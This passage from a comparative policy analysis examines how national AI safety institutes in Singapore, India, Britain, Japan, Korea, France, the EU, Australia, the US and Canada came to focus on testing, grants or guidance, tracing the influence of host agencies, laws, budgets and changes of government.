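The best-documented work of Singapore's institute is testing. It jointly led the multilingual evaluations with Britain and reportedly red-teamed a frontier model. If strong hubs led governments to choose grants, the institute should mainly fund other researchers. Singapore has four official languages, which gives its government a good reason, unrelated to budgets, developers or hubs, to care about how models behave outside English.

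In 2026 the institute also wrote about how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone, according to the AI Security Institute. A company's customer-service chatbot, for instance, may combine a language model with instructions, search tools, company documents and filters. A model that behaves well alone could still reveal a customer's data once it has access to those documents. The Singaporean post recommends testing systems in realistic environments and using a combination of fixed rules, language models and people to judge the results.

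Singapore counts against the idea that an academic hub leads to grants, but not decisively. Public descriptions don't show whether the centre spends most of its money on testing or research. The original S$50 million could also be called a grant, since the government paid a university centre to do research. Singapore therefore resembles Canada if we look at what the ministry does, but it resembles Britain if we look at the centre, whose own staff do the work. The definition of core function is based on what the institute itself does, so Singapore counts as a research and testing body.

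The hub had a much clearer effect on where the work is done. Singapore already had a suitable centre and gave it the new role, so the government did not have to set up a new organisation. A similar government without such a centre could have given the same tasks to a ministry or an agency.

### India's network

India announced its institute in January 2025 and planned to spread the work across a network of academic partners. The country had many technical universities but no national centre comparable to Singapore's, so a network was an obvious choice.

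Mohanty and Bharadwaj had argued for an Indian institute seven months earlier. They thought that being able to test AI could help counteract burdensome regulation and make it easier for companies to work across international markets, and they wanted India to stay in the international discussions on AI safety. None of these reasons concerns universities. Safety was already one of the seven parts of India's national AI programme, and work on domestic safety tools had begun, so the institute could build on research the government already supported.

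The network is not enough to show what India's institute mainly does, because the same universities could receive grants for their own ideas, run commissioned tests or draft guidance for companies. Canada's three institutes have done some of each. A government can choose academic partners before deciding what it wants from them. India therefore supports the hub claim only weakly, in that its universities take part in the work, and it should stay unclassified.

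### The Alan Turing Institute

Britain already had a national AI institute when ministers created the taskforce in 2023. Five leading universities founded the Alan Turing Institute with public support in 2015, and it added AI to its mission in 2017. Ministers could have given it the £100 million, or at least a large part of the safety research, but they built a team inside the technology ministry instead, which suggests that strong hubs don't determine what governments do.

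In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked how the remits of the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute differed. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that their work was complementary, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). She said the AI Security Institute gives governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It researches those risks and their possible effects, and develops ways to reduce them. She described the Turing's job as doing world-class research, helping to train people and informing public debate.

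On this account, one body serves the government and the other serves research and the wider public. The division is sensible, but the answer came more than two years after ministers created the taskforce. It doesn't mention testing or explain why the government could not have paid the Turing to do the safety institute's work. Two public bodies with separate jobs will look complementary, whatever the original reason for separating them.

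Clark's answer also suggests a possible reason. The technology secretary had proposed that the Turing move towards national security, defence and sovereignty. Clark explained that the Turing was independent and was handling the change internally. Ministers could only propose a new direction to the Turing, while they could order their own taskforce to adopt one. With the Bletchley summit months away, that control probably made a ministry team more attractive than an independent institute with several university founders.

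Hogarth believed that the leading expertise had moved from universities to companies, which was another argument against a university-based institute. Canada's government had a more favourable view of its academics. Both may have been right about their own countries, since Britain could recruit from DeepMind in London, while many of Canada's best-known AI researchers still worked at its universities.

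The academic hub explanation doesn't cover Britain if it applies only to countries that lack money and domestic developers. Of the other three countries, Canada fits reasonably well, Singapore fits badly, and India can't yet count as evidence either way. With one good case and one poor one, the explanation has little support.

| Jurisdiction | Academic base | Its part in the institute | Core function |
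|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Mila, Vector and Amii | Receives most of the money through CIFAR | Grant-making, by a small margin |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | Serves as the institute | Unsettled: research and testing |
| India | Universities across the country | Work as partners in a network | Not classified |
| UK | Alan Turing Institute and leading universities | Supplies staff and outside research | In-house testing |

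All four governments had academics to draw on, and each used them differently. An academic base makes grant-making practical because it provides people to fund. This is a fairly weak constraint, since governments can also fund people abroad. Canada's programme is open to international experts, and in July 2025 the country joined Britain in a C$1 million partnership to fund research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

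Academic hubs mainly affect who carries out an institute's work, and they may influence which risks it studies. They have much less effect on its choice between grants, tests and standards. In Canada, the hubs probably drew some money away from the government's own laboratories, and their researchers probably preferred their own projects to routine testing. But the government set the terms of the C$27 million and could have used it to pay Vector to test every major new model.

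## Institutes placed inside existing agencies in Japan, Korea, France, the EU and Australia

Singapore gave the role of safety institute to an existing university centre. Japan, Korea, France and the EU also relied on existing bodies, mostly agencies and laboratories. Their choice suggests a rival explanation, that an institute continues its host body's work or performs duties already set by law, regardless of its budget or which AI companies are nearby.

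A resemblance between an institute's work and its host agency's is weak evidence that the host shaped that work, because a large public agency does so many things that almost any new task will resemble an old one. NIST, for example, both writes standards and tests products. Stronger evidence would be particular projects, documents and staff that existed before the institute and contributed to its early work.

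### Japan's guides

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, announced the Japanese institute in December 2023. He wanted it to research ways to evaluate safety and create standards, according to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*. The government opened it on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which runs the national examinations for IT engineers and advises companies on cybersecurity.

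*Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the announcement by Japan's economy ministry, METI, attributes the launch to growing international interest in AI safety. METI promised to contribute the knowledge and contacts it had built up through IPA and through AIST, a large national research laboratory.

In practice the institute's office was part of IPA. A plan from the Cabinet Office (2024) created five teams within IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center and made the centre's head the institute's secretary general. The head was Kenji Hiramoto, who had run the centre since July 2023, according to the institute's introduction of its leaders. Under the plan, the technical team would conduct surveys and consider how to red-team, while another team would study evaluation based on the government's AI guidelines for businesses.

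One of the institute's first publications, in April 2024, was a "crosswalk" that matched terms and concepts in the Japanese business guidelines with those in NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Officials had started this work in January, before the institute existed, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). In July the institute published a Japanese translation of the NIST framework. In September it published two guides for companies, one on what to check when evaluating an AI system and the other on how to run a red-teaming exercise.

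The evaluation guide builds on the business guidelines, which two ministries produced by merging and updating older ones. The institute also published surveys of AI security risks with IPA and counted IPA's new edition of the national digital skill standards among its own activities. Japan passes the stricter test because the projects, documents and staff all came from existing bodies. But much of the material came from the ministries rather than IPA, so the host explanation works for Japan only if it also covers the ministries that direct IPA.

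The host may also have limited the institute's work through its staffing. The institute's staff came mainly on secondment from companies and ministries, alongside IPA employees, according to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2024). Digital Watch reported that many of them, including leaders, worked part-time and kept their jobs in industry. Akiko Murakami, the executive director, was also chief data officer of an insurance company. In January 2025 the institute had about 30 people, including part-timers.

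The institute described itself as a "virtual organization" whose participating bodies had different rules for managing information. It also found that restrictions on civil servants' pay and conditions made recruitment harder. Both problems matter more for testing than for writing guides. A developer would probably hesitate to give an unreleased model to people who also worked for other companies, particularly if they had no common rules for keeping it secret. The government could therefore have ended up with a guidance body without deciding against testing.

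The American institute also began inside an agency that writes guidance, and its first tasks were similar. But it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic by August 2024, while the Japanese institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Similar hosts could explain why both institutes started with guidance, and having frontier developers in the country could explain why the American one moved to testing sooner.

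The start may also have been similar simply because Japanese officials borrowed some of their priorities from NIST. They spent much of 2024 translating the American agency's framework and comparing it with their own guidelines.

The institute's work changed while IPA remained its host. In September 2025 the institute released free software for evaluating AI systems, and in March 2026 it announced plans to develop its own capacity for evaluations. By July, with its office still at IPA, it had an evaluation and research team, according to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026).

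### A Korean laboratory and a French federation

The Korean government made its plan for an institute official at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to 유, 노 and colleagues, researchers at a Korean software policy institute. They link the plan to growing worry about deepfakes, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI, and to the institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan had already founded. The Korean institute opened that November at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a public laboratory best known for telecommunications research.

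The government planned for the institute to do technical research as well as evaluation and policy work, a mix that suits a laboratory. Its later work seems to follow the plan. In October 2026 it held a technical workshop with its Japanese counterpart. According to 日本時事新聞, a small Japanese news site, the Korean institute presented policy research, model evaluation and multimodal red-teaming, in which testers attack models that handle images or sound as well as text.

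What staff present at a workshop is weak evidence of what the institute mainly does, because they may present their most interesting work even if they spend most of their time on something else. It is also unclear which of ETRI's earlier projects, if any, became part of the institute. Korea therefore fits the host explanation but does not pass the stricter test.

Japan and Korea both had developers of general-purpose models, but none at the frontier, and both governments founded their institutes in 2024, after seeing the British and American ones. Japan placed its institute in an agency that gives advice and sets skill standards, and announced that the institute would do no research and development of its own. Korea placed its institute in a laboratory and included technical research from the start.

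The developers in the two countries were similar enough that they probably don't explain this difference. The host agencies might, but then the Japanese government's choice of IPA also needs an explanation, because Japan had laboratories too. AIST, the research institute RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics all became partners of the Japanese institute, and any of them could have offered more technical staff than IPA.

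France had an evaluation programme before it had a safety institute. According to CSIS, Inria, the national institute for computing research, and LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, announced a joint programme in May 2024 to develop tests for general-purpose AI models. The Centre for Future Generations dates the resulting evaluation centre to July. It was to create new tests, provide the infrastructure for running them and organise a recurring evaluation campaign.

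At the end of January 2025 the French government announced INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. It brought together LNE, Inria, the national cybersecurity agency and a government unit that analyses digital platforms, without creating a new legal entity. The members kept their own staff. The government asked them to analyse risks to national security, support AI regulation and evaluate models' performance and reliability.

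France passes the stricter test more easily than Korea, because LNE and Inria had started their evaluation programme eight months before INESIA was set up. The institute gave this work a new name and added partners. It is hard to tell how the members have divided their effort since then, because each has its own budget and many unrelated duties. France took part in the international network's joint tests in 2025, but this does not show that testing is INESIA's main job.

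France and Korea have similar domestic developers, though Mistral was arguably closer to the frontier than any Korean company. Both countries gave the role to technical bodies and planned evaluation work. If governments chose testing only when they had frontier developers, neither country should have planned much of it, and if any capable developer were enough, Japan should have planned it too. The type of host agency fits all three countries better than their developers do, though the evidence for Korea is limited to planned work because few results have been published so far.

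France and Korea also fit the hub claim poorly. France has publicly funded university centres for AI, and Korea has strong technical universities such as KAIST. Neither country had a frontier developer under the strict threshold, and neither is known to have given its institute a large budget. The claim therefore predicts grants to those universities, but both governments turned to state laboratories instead. Inria could count as a hub, since many of its teams work at universities, but then France would resemble Singapore, where the hub does the technical work itself.

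The type of agency that hosts an institute can be a poor guide to the institute's work. LNE and NIST are both national metrology bodies, and both became involved in AI safety through evaluation. But LNE spends much of its time testing and certifying products for clients, while NIST is better known for methods and voluntary standards that others apply. The French body started with evaluation campaigns and the American one mostly with guidance, a difference that would have been hard to predict just from knowing that both hosts were measurement laboratories.

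### The EU AI Office and its legal duties

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in January 2024, weeks after negotiators agreed on the AI Act and about six months before the act came into force. The office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, which had drafted the act. Its official purpose was to apply the new law across the EU. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Commission gave it the duties of a safety institute later, when governments announced the international network.

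The EU AI Office is the strongest evidence that law determines what an institute does, because the AI Act required it to prepare codes of practice whatever its budget. Article 56 required the codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, CSIS reported. They would help developers of the most capable models identify, assess, manage and report serious risks. The Commission published its code for general-purpose models that July, two months late.

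The office's funding also resulted from its task. The Commission had agreed to enforce a law and needed staff to do so, so it moved money from existing budgets to set up the office. Only one of the office's five units was responsible for safety. Digital Watch found it unclear whether that unit would have the people and funding to test models on the same scale as other institutes.

The act does let the office test models when it investigates possible breaches, and the office can ask developers to correct problems. But the act delayed enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than a year after the deadline for the codes. This timetable is a better explanation of why the office produced a code first than a shortage of money or of European frontier developers.

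These powers also weaken one reason to think that domestic AI developers explain what an institute does. The AI Office can demand information from an American company that offers its models in Europe, so it does not depend on goodwill for access. It still needs engineers who can understand the information, and they are easier to find in San Francisco or London than in Brussels.

Developers could have influenced the office indirectly by influencing the law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, long before Mistral existed, so European frontier companies cannot explain the original decision to regulate. In November 2023, however, the French, German and Italian governments argued for lighter rules on companies that train foundation models, partly to protect Mistral and its German rival Aleph Alpha. Domestic developers therefore seem to have affected how strictly the EU would regulate.

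The Centre for Future Generations argues that the AI Office is not really a safety institute, and suggests leaving safety research to a new scientific organisation, which it compares to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its point about the office's purpose is reasonable, but it complicates any comparison of institutes. Excluding the AI Office would remove the only case in which a law clearly came first, but including it makes law look like a better explanation of what institutes do, partly because a regulator is then counted as an institute.

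The legal explanation fits Korea and Japan much less well. The Korean parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, a month after the country's institute opened. Japan's AI law followed in mid-2025, more than a year after its institute opened. Officials could have known what was in the drafts, but neither law created the institutes' initial duties.

A later law can still change an institute's work. The Japan AI Safety Institute reports that a December 2025 Cabinet plan, made under the Japanese law, called for it to double its staff and carry out technical evaluations of models.

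Mistral is subject to both France and the EU, so a difference in developers cannot explain why the Commission wrote rules for general-purpose models while French state bodies developed tests. Their different legal responsibilities probably explain it. The AI Act already covered Mistral, so France did not need INESIA to write rules for the company, and the institute could concentrate on evaluation and support for enforcement. The two cases are therefore not independent, and if France were outside the EU, its institute might have had a different job.

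### Australia's new team

Australia endorsed the Seoul statement in May 2024 but did not announce an institute until November 2025. The government placed it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and planned to open it in early 2026. Ministers promised A$29.9 million in the National AI Plan that December. If the money covers four years, as is common for Australian budget measures, the institute has about A$7.5 million (around US$5 million) a year, which is less than Canada's institute receives.

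Ministers wanted Australia's institute to monitor and test new AI systems, share what it learned and advise regulators where existing laws were inadequate. These plans would fit either testing or advisory work. The institute's best-known step since then is the May 2026 agreement with Britain to share findings on frontier models. That month, The New York Times listed Australia among countries with institutes similar to Britain's, but the list does not describe what any of them do.

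Australia's institute should stay unclassified until there is more work to judge. Like the British institute, it belongs to a ministry responsible for science and technology, so if the type of host determined an institute's function, it should become a testing team like Britain's. Australia has no frontier developer and its institute has a small budget, so the explanations based on domestic developers and budget predict that it will do something else, perhaps rely on Britain's tests. Australia is one of the few cases in which the explanations still give different predictions.

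The host explanation doesn't account for Britain's institute, which has done the most testing, even if it accounts for several that have done less. The British ministry had only one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived, so there was hardly anything technical for the institute to inherit.

| Jurisdiction | Founded | Host | Staff | First work | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | IPA | About 30 in January 2025 | Comparison of guidelines, then guides for companies | Existing work at the host and ministries |
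| Korea | November 2024 | ETRI | Unknown | Evaluation, policy and technical research planned | Host, but only loosely |
| France | January 2025 | Several state bodies | Spread across the members | Evaluation programme begun in 2024 | Existing work at LNE and Inria |
| EU | January 2024 | European Commission | About 50 expected in the safety unit | Code of practice | AI Act |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry ministry | Unknown | Cooperation with Britain | Too early to tell |

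### Why governments chose these hosts

Even where an institute continues its host's work, the host may not be the cause. A government that wants guidance will pick an agency that writes guidance, as the White House may have done with NIST, and a government that wants research will pick a laboratory. The best way to separate the host's influence from the government's original aim is to find a government that chose its host for speed or cost and see whether the institute still took on the host's work.

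Japan seems to have placed its institute inside IPA partly for speed, although no official appears to have said so. The government opened the institute about two months after Kishida's announcement, only slightly later than the January date he had set. A new independent agency would have needed its own law, but IPA could supply an office, a legal identity and a secretary general immediately. Using secondees also meant that the government did not have to fill every post through open recruitment.

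However, Kishida had already asked for evaluation methods and standards in December. The public documents do not show when officials chose IPA as the host. If they chose it after his request, that choice can't have prompted the request. He may have wanted guidance first and then found IPA a convenient place to produce it.

Digital Watch reported that under Kishida's plan the institute might also accredit AI companies, an idea that fits neither explanation well. If institutes simply inherited their hosts' habits, this should have been among the parts of the plan most likely to survive, because IPA has long experience of national examinations. But METI's provisional list of tasks from February 2024 does not mention it. The institute later studied how to combine the certification of organisations with that of AI products, which is preparatory work rather than accreditation.

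France supports the objection more clearly. Pooling existing bodies was cheap and easier than creating a new one, but LNE and Inria were already developing tests together when the government announced INESIA, and it probably chose them for that reason. Their involvement helps explain how France could start evaluations early, but it is poor evidence that they caused the government to want evaluations.

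The objection is weakest for the EU. The Commission had already designed the AI Office for the AI Act when it gave the office the role of safety institute. It used the body it had rather than looking for a host that suited an institute, and the office kept its legal duties. Singapore similarly used its existing university centre.

Germany may soon provide a cleaner test. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the German government formally decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute. They describe its beginnings as "virtual" and its scope as unsettled. They argue for making it a state-controlled private limited company, partly so that it could offer better pay and work more flexibly.

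If the German government chooses a host for its institute before deciding the institute's tasks, and those tasks then resemble the host's previous work, that would be strong evidence for the host explanation. A match would be much weaker evidence if ministers wrote the task list first. A German institute would fall outside the group founded between 2023 and 2025, but it would be one of the few cases researchers could follow while the decision was still open.

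The host explanation best withstands the objection when it concerns the host's rules, as the German debate over pay suggests. Even when a government picks a host because it already wants a certain function, those rules can determine how much of that function the institute can perform. A ministry that wants testing will struggle if its pay scales deter engineers or its information rules deter developers. Japan's institute reported both difficulties, and Britain avoided at least some of them by paying far more than usual civil service salaries.

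### Seoul, Paris and the British example

Governments also copied one another. In a February 2024 paper, Japan's Cabinet Office and IPA explained that Japan was founding an institute "as in" the United States and Britain. METI named the American and British institutes as partners in its launch announcement. Both documents date from the founding, so they are better evidence than later accounts.

In May 2025 a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) traced the institute's founding to the British summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, an agreement on AI principles that Japan had led in the G7. The July 2026 version names only the Hiroshima process. The change may have been made only to simplify the slide, but someone who read only the later version would miss the British influence.

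Imitation explains the name and timing of Japan's institute fairly well but explains its work poorly, because officials who simply copied Britain would have built a team to test frontier models. Japan adopted the British name, used American guidance as a model and ruled out research and development of its own. Existing contacts with NIST may have influenced what Japan chose to copy, since the crosswalk had already begun when the institute opened.

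Summits had a similar effect. The Korean government hosted the Seoul summit with Britain and needed something to announce there. In October 2024 CSIS suggested that France might use the Paris summit in February 2025 to name its institute, as Korea had used the Seoul summit. The French government announced INESIA about ten days before the Paris meeting. CSIS could make that forecast from the diplomatic calendar, without information about the institute's budget or Mistral's models.

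The summit schedule does not explain why Korea chose a laboratory and France a federation, since both governments attended the same meetings and signed the same statement. Summit deadlines may still have influenced the institutes' work by favouring existing hosts, because a new organisation takes time to build. But France's evaluation programme was already under way, so the summit can have affected only its name and its partners.

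Membership of the network gave governments another reason to found institutes. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) warned that it could be wasteful for every country to create an institute to join, and suggested that regional institutes could represent some countries. This risk was real but limited, since Kenya and Australia joined without an institute. Australia announced one 18 months later, when no AI summit was taking place.

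The network can also make it easier for a member not to test models. Adan and colleagues pointed out that sharing results would keep institutes informed even if only some had access to the models. They expected companies and security agencies to resist sharing everything, so governments still have some reason to run their own tests.

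## What changed when budgets and governments changed

Countries differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate one explanation. Japan and Korea, for example, differ in much more than their institutes' host agencies. Fewer things differ when one institute is compared at two points in time. Britain had much the same universities and AI developers in 2026 as in 2023, but its government and its institute's budget had both changed. Universities and developers therefore can't easily explain a change in the institute's work over those years.

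If budget determines what an institute does, an institute that receives much more money should move towards testing, and one with a flat budget should carry on as before. The developer and hub claims predict little change in Britain, the United States or Canada, because DeepMind stayed in London, most frontier developers stayed in California, and Canada kept its three national AI institutes. If institutes do what the government of the day wants, their work should change when a new government takes office.

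Britain is a weak test of the budget claim because its institute already mainly tested models, so extra money could not cause a shift to testing. The United States is a better test of politics than of budget, because the presidency changed while the institute's budget hardly did. Canada was the only country whose institute mainly gave grants and was promised much more money.

### More money and a new name in Britain

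The British institute published its first test results in May 2024. They covered five publicly available language models, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. According to the technology ministry's annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026), the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models in total and had over 100 technical staff. It had also secured access agreements with the main frontier developers.

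The AI Security Institute's technical team more than tripled in under two years, while its budget rose by only about a third, from roughly £50 million a year to the £66 million the institute reports. The budget per technical employee therefore fell from over £1.5 million to about £660,000. This rough comparison suggests that the institute's early limit was how fast it could hire. A government that gives a new institute a large budget may wait two years for the testing it paid for.

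The government gave the institute £240 million in the Spending Review of June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Whether this is an increase depends on how many years it covers, because the review set most day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and investment budgets for four. Over three years, it comes to £80 million a year, about a fifth more than £66 million. Over four years, it comes to £60 million a year, which would be a cut of almost a tenth. Either way, the new budgets started after the period the annual report covers, so they can't explain the growth in testing up to March 2026.

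Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and in February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He created a team to work with the interior ministry on criminal misuse, and instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

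In his letter, Kyle also warned that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The letter therefore does not support some press reports' interpretation that the new name meant Britain had dropped its interest in safety. The new government changed the institute's list of risks more than the kind of work it did.

Testing also continued after one of Sunak's original reasons for it no longer applied. He had presented it as an alternative to rushing into legislation, whereas Labour had promised a law for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour's ministers still kept the institute and told it to test more widely. They would have had less use for it if they had seen testing only as a substitute for regulation.

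The institute's place in government changed in the summer of 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and disbanded the technology ministry. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, worried about lost momentum because he estimated that a reorganisation takes 12 months, enough time for three generations of frontier models.

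If an institute takes on the kind of work its host does, a move to the centre of government should eventually bring more policy advice and less laboratory work, but it is too early to tell whether this will happen. The institute was also close to the prime minister before the move, because Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

That October the government announced another £120 million for the institute to pay for testing, research and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no period for the spending. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, more than half of the institute's previous annual funding. The British institute's emphasis on standards is fairly new, and with that much money it can add this work without giving up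 its tests.

### British grants beside Canada's

The British institute also became a large funder of outside research. Its first programme, the £8.5 million systemic safety scheme, began with £4 million for around 20 projects on subjects such as deepfakes, misinformation and the use of AI in healthcare and energy. It ran the scheme with two existing public research funders, so it did not have to set up a grants office from scratch. The institute named 20 recipients in April 2025.

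A second programme, the Alignment Project, is larger. It began in July 2025 with £15.9 million from a coalition that included Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian institute, according to Government of Canada (2025). It offers researchers grants and computing power, and its private partners offer investment to companies that work on alignment. By February 2026 it had £27 million and was funding 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute.

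The institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding. Canada's research stream, which CIFAR manages, is C$27 million. The Canadian announcement lists the Alignment Project's value as C$29 million and £15.9 million, which implies a rate of C$1.82 to the pound. At that rate, C$27 million is about £14.8 million, so the two institutes have committed almost the same amount to outside research.

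| Funding | Sum as announced | In pounds at C$1.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's research stream | C$27m | £14.8m |
| British institute's own figure for grants | Over £15m | Over £15m |
| British systemic safety scheme | £8.5m | £8.5m |
| Alignment Project, with partners | £27m | £27m |
| One Canadian Catalyst Grant | C$100,000 | £55,000 |
| Largest systemic safety grant | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Largest Alignment Project grant | C$1.8m | £1.0m |

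The match is less exact than it looks. The institute writes of "mobilizing" its £15 million, which could include partners' money, and it doesn't say what period the figure covers. The two British programmes add up to £35.5 million, so the £15 million probably excludes partners' money or dates from before the Alignment Project grew. CIFAR contributed C$1 million to that project on behalf of Canada's institute, so both countries may be counting that money.

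Grants are still a small part of the British institute's work. At £66 million a year, the institute would receive £330 million over five years, the period covered by Canada's founding budget. Its £15 million for grants would be less than 5 percent of that, and even the full £35.5 million would be about 11 percent. Canada, by contrast, assigned 54 percent of its institute's money to the research stream.

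The two institutes therefore committed similar sums to outside researchers. This fits the weaker claim about money, that a small budget forces an institute to specialise. It is harder to reconcile with the hub claim, because Britain also kept its tests.

### The American institute under another president

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has the same initials as the Canadian institute. Lutnick said that innovators would no longer face limits imposed in the name of national security.

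The centre's work changed much less than the language used to describe it. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the main role "more or less the same". The centre stayed within NIST, kept its voluntary agreements with companies, and continued to evaluate models and write guidance. The U.S. Department of Commerce also gave it two tasks that were more political: looking for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

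That autumn the centre published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with leading American ones, as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports. DeepSeek lets anyone download its main models, so the testers did not need an access agreement. An institute in a country without a domestic developer could have done the same testing if it had enough engineers and computing power.

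Congress gave the centre US$10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund brought the total to about US$15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Testing grew considerably on this nearly flat budget. At the end of 2024 the institute had published two pre-release tests, both with the British institute, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Some were probably much smaller than others, so testing grew less than the count did. Transformer reports that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American centre. If that refers to Britain's 100 technical staff, the American centre had about 30, compared with about a dozen in October 2024.

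The new administration had more effect on who ran the centre and who saw its results. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its director. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

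By November Burns's successor had also left, and the head of NIST was acting as the centre's director. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published by ABC News, 2026). Critics feared that political staff might alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money.

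By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In late September Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI for the time being, so the new name isn't evidence that the centre's function changed. The centre still describes itself as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

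Without published assessments, outsiders can no longer check how much testing the centre does. Two unnamed sources told Transformer in July that it was continuing as it had under Biden. The centre's visible work now includes guidance, such as a NIST document on preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation. Its staff may spend most of their time on tests, even though its visible work resembles that of a standards body. The safest classification is still the earlier one, which covers both testing and standards work.

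Senior officials have not agreed on the balance between standards and testing either. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that the centre should concentrate on standards because NIST was good at them. In July he said that testing and evaluation needed money and highly skilled people, who could earn much more in the private sector. He may have changed his mind, or his answer may only reflect the subject of the July hearing, which was the centre's resources.

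The American centre seems to have kept doing the same kind of work despite changes in administration and budget. This stability would be expected if domestic AI developers explained the centre's work, but it is only weak evidence for that explanation, because an agency with trained staff and signed agreements will often continue its work simply because it has no reason to stop.

Having developers in the same country also did not make the American centre the more productive tester, judging by the published documents. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found, according to Transformer. The British institute had almost six times the American centre's funding. The American centre may have reported its findings privately, particularly if they were classified,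 so the documents aren't enough to determine which institute found more. But the developers valued the foreign institute's work enough to cite it.

### Canada's second C$50 million

In AI for All, a national strategy published on 4 June 2026, the Canadian government promised to expand the institute so that it could "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). The institute would receive C$50 million, as much as its founding budget (Digital Watch, *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*).

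The stated plan fits the budget claim better than the hub and developer claims, under which the institute would continue to focus on grants. But the plan has not yet led to much testing.

The institute's money will support technical research and the monitoring of new risks as well as model evaluations, according to *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, a summary by the law firm Blakes. Darpan Magazine (2026) called the strategy "light on timelines and details". The strategy covers five years. If the institute's money is also spread over five years, it adds C$10 million a year and doubles the annual budget while the new and existing funding overlap.

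What the institute does will depend more on how it divides the new money than on the total. CIFAR's research stream averages C$5.4 million a year. If the institute spent all of the additional C$10 million on evaluations, testing would overtake grants and become its core function. If CIFAR again received 54 percent, the institute would remain a grant-maker, but twice as large.

By the end of 2026 the institute had published little testing of its own. In July its list of findings and best practices contained only the blog post about reporting evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The October agreement with Britain covers regular exchanges about frontier models and evaluation methods. It also puts work on common security standards first among its three areas of action, according to the department.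 Half a year is a short time to hire a testing team, and Britain's institute took longer than that to grow.

The institute had its closest contact with a frontier company before the new funding, when it obtained OpenAI's protocols in April 2026, two months before the strategy. The minister wanted answers after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. CityNews reported that the killer had evaded OpenAI's ban with a second account, which gave the government an obvious reason to examine how the company enforced its rules. The minister's request and public anger were enough to start this work on the original budget.

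An agreement with Cohere is weaker evidence of a move towards testing. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a set of briefing notes for the minister, cites the agreement as an example of the institute's partnerships on safety research and testing. Elsewhere, the notes describe the agreement's purpose as finding uses for Cohere's products in public services and securing Canadian AI capacity. The agreement may serve both purposes, but the notes don't describe any test of a Cohere model.

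Meanwhile, Canada continued to fund outside researchers. CIFAR committed another C$1 million to a global safety initiative in February 2026 and awarded more than C$1 million for research on social and technical problems in March, according to the news list beside Davidson's review. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) reports that the June strategy also pays for about 70 more CIFAR research chairs and puts C$130 million into commercialising AI research.

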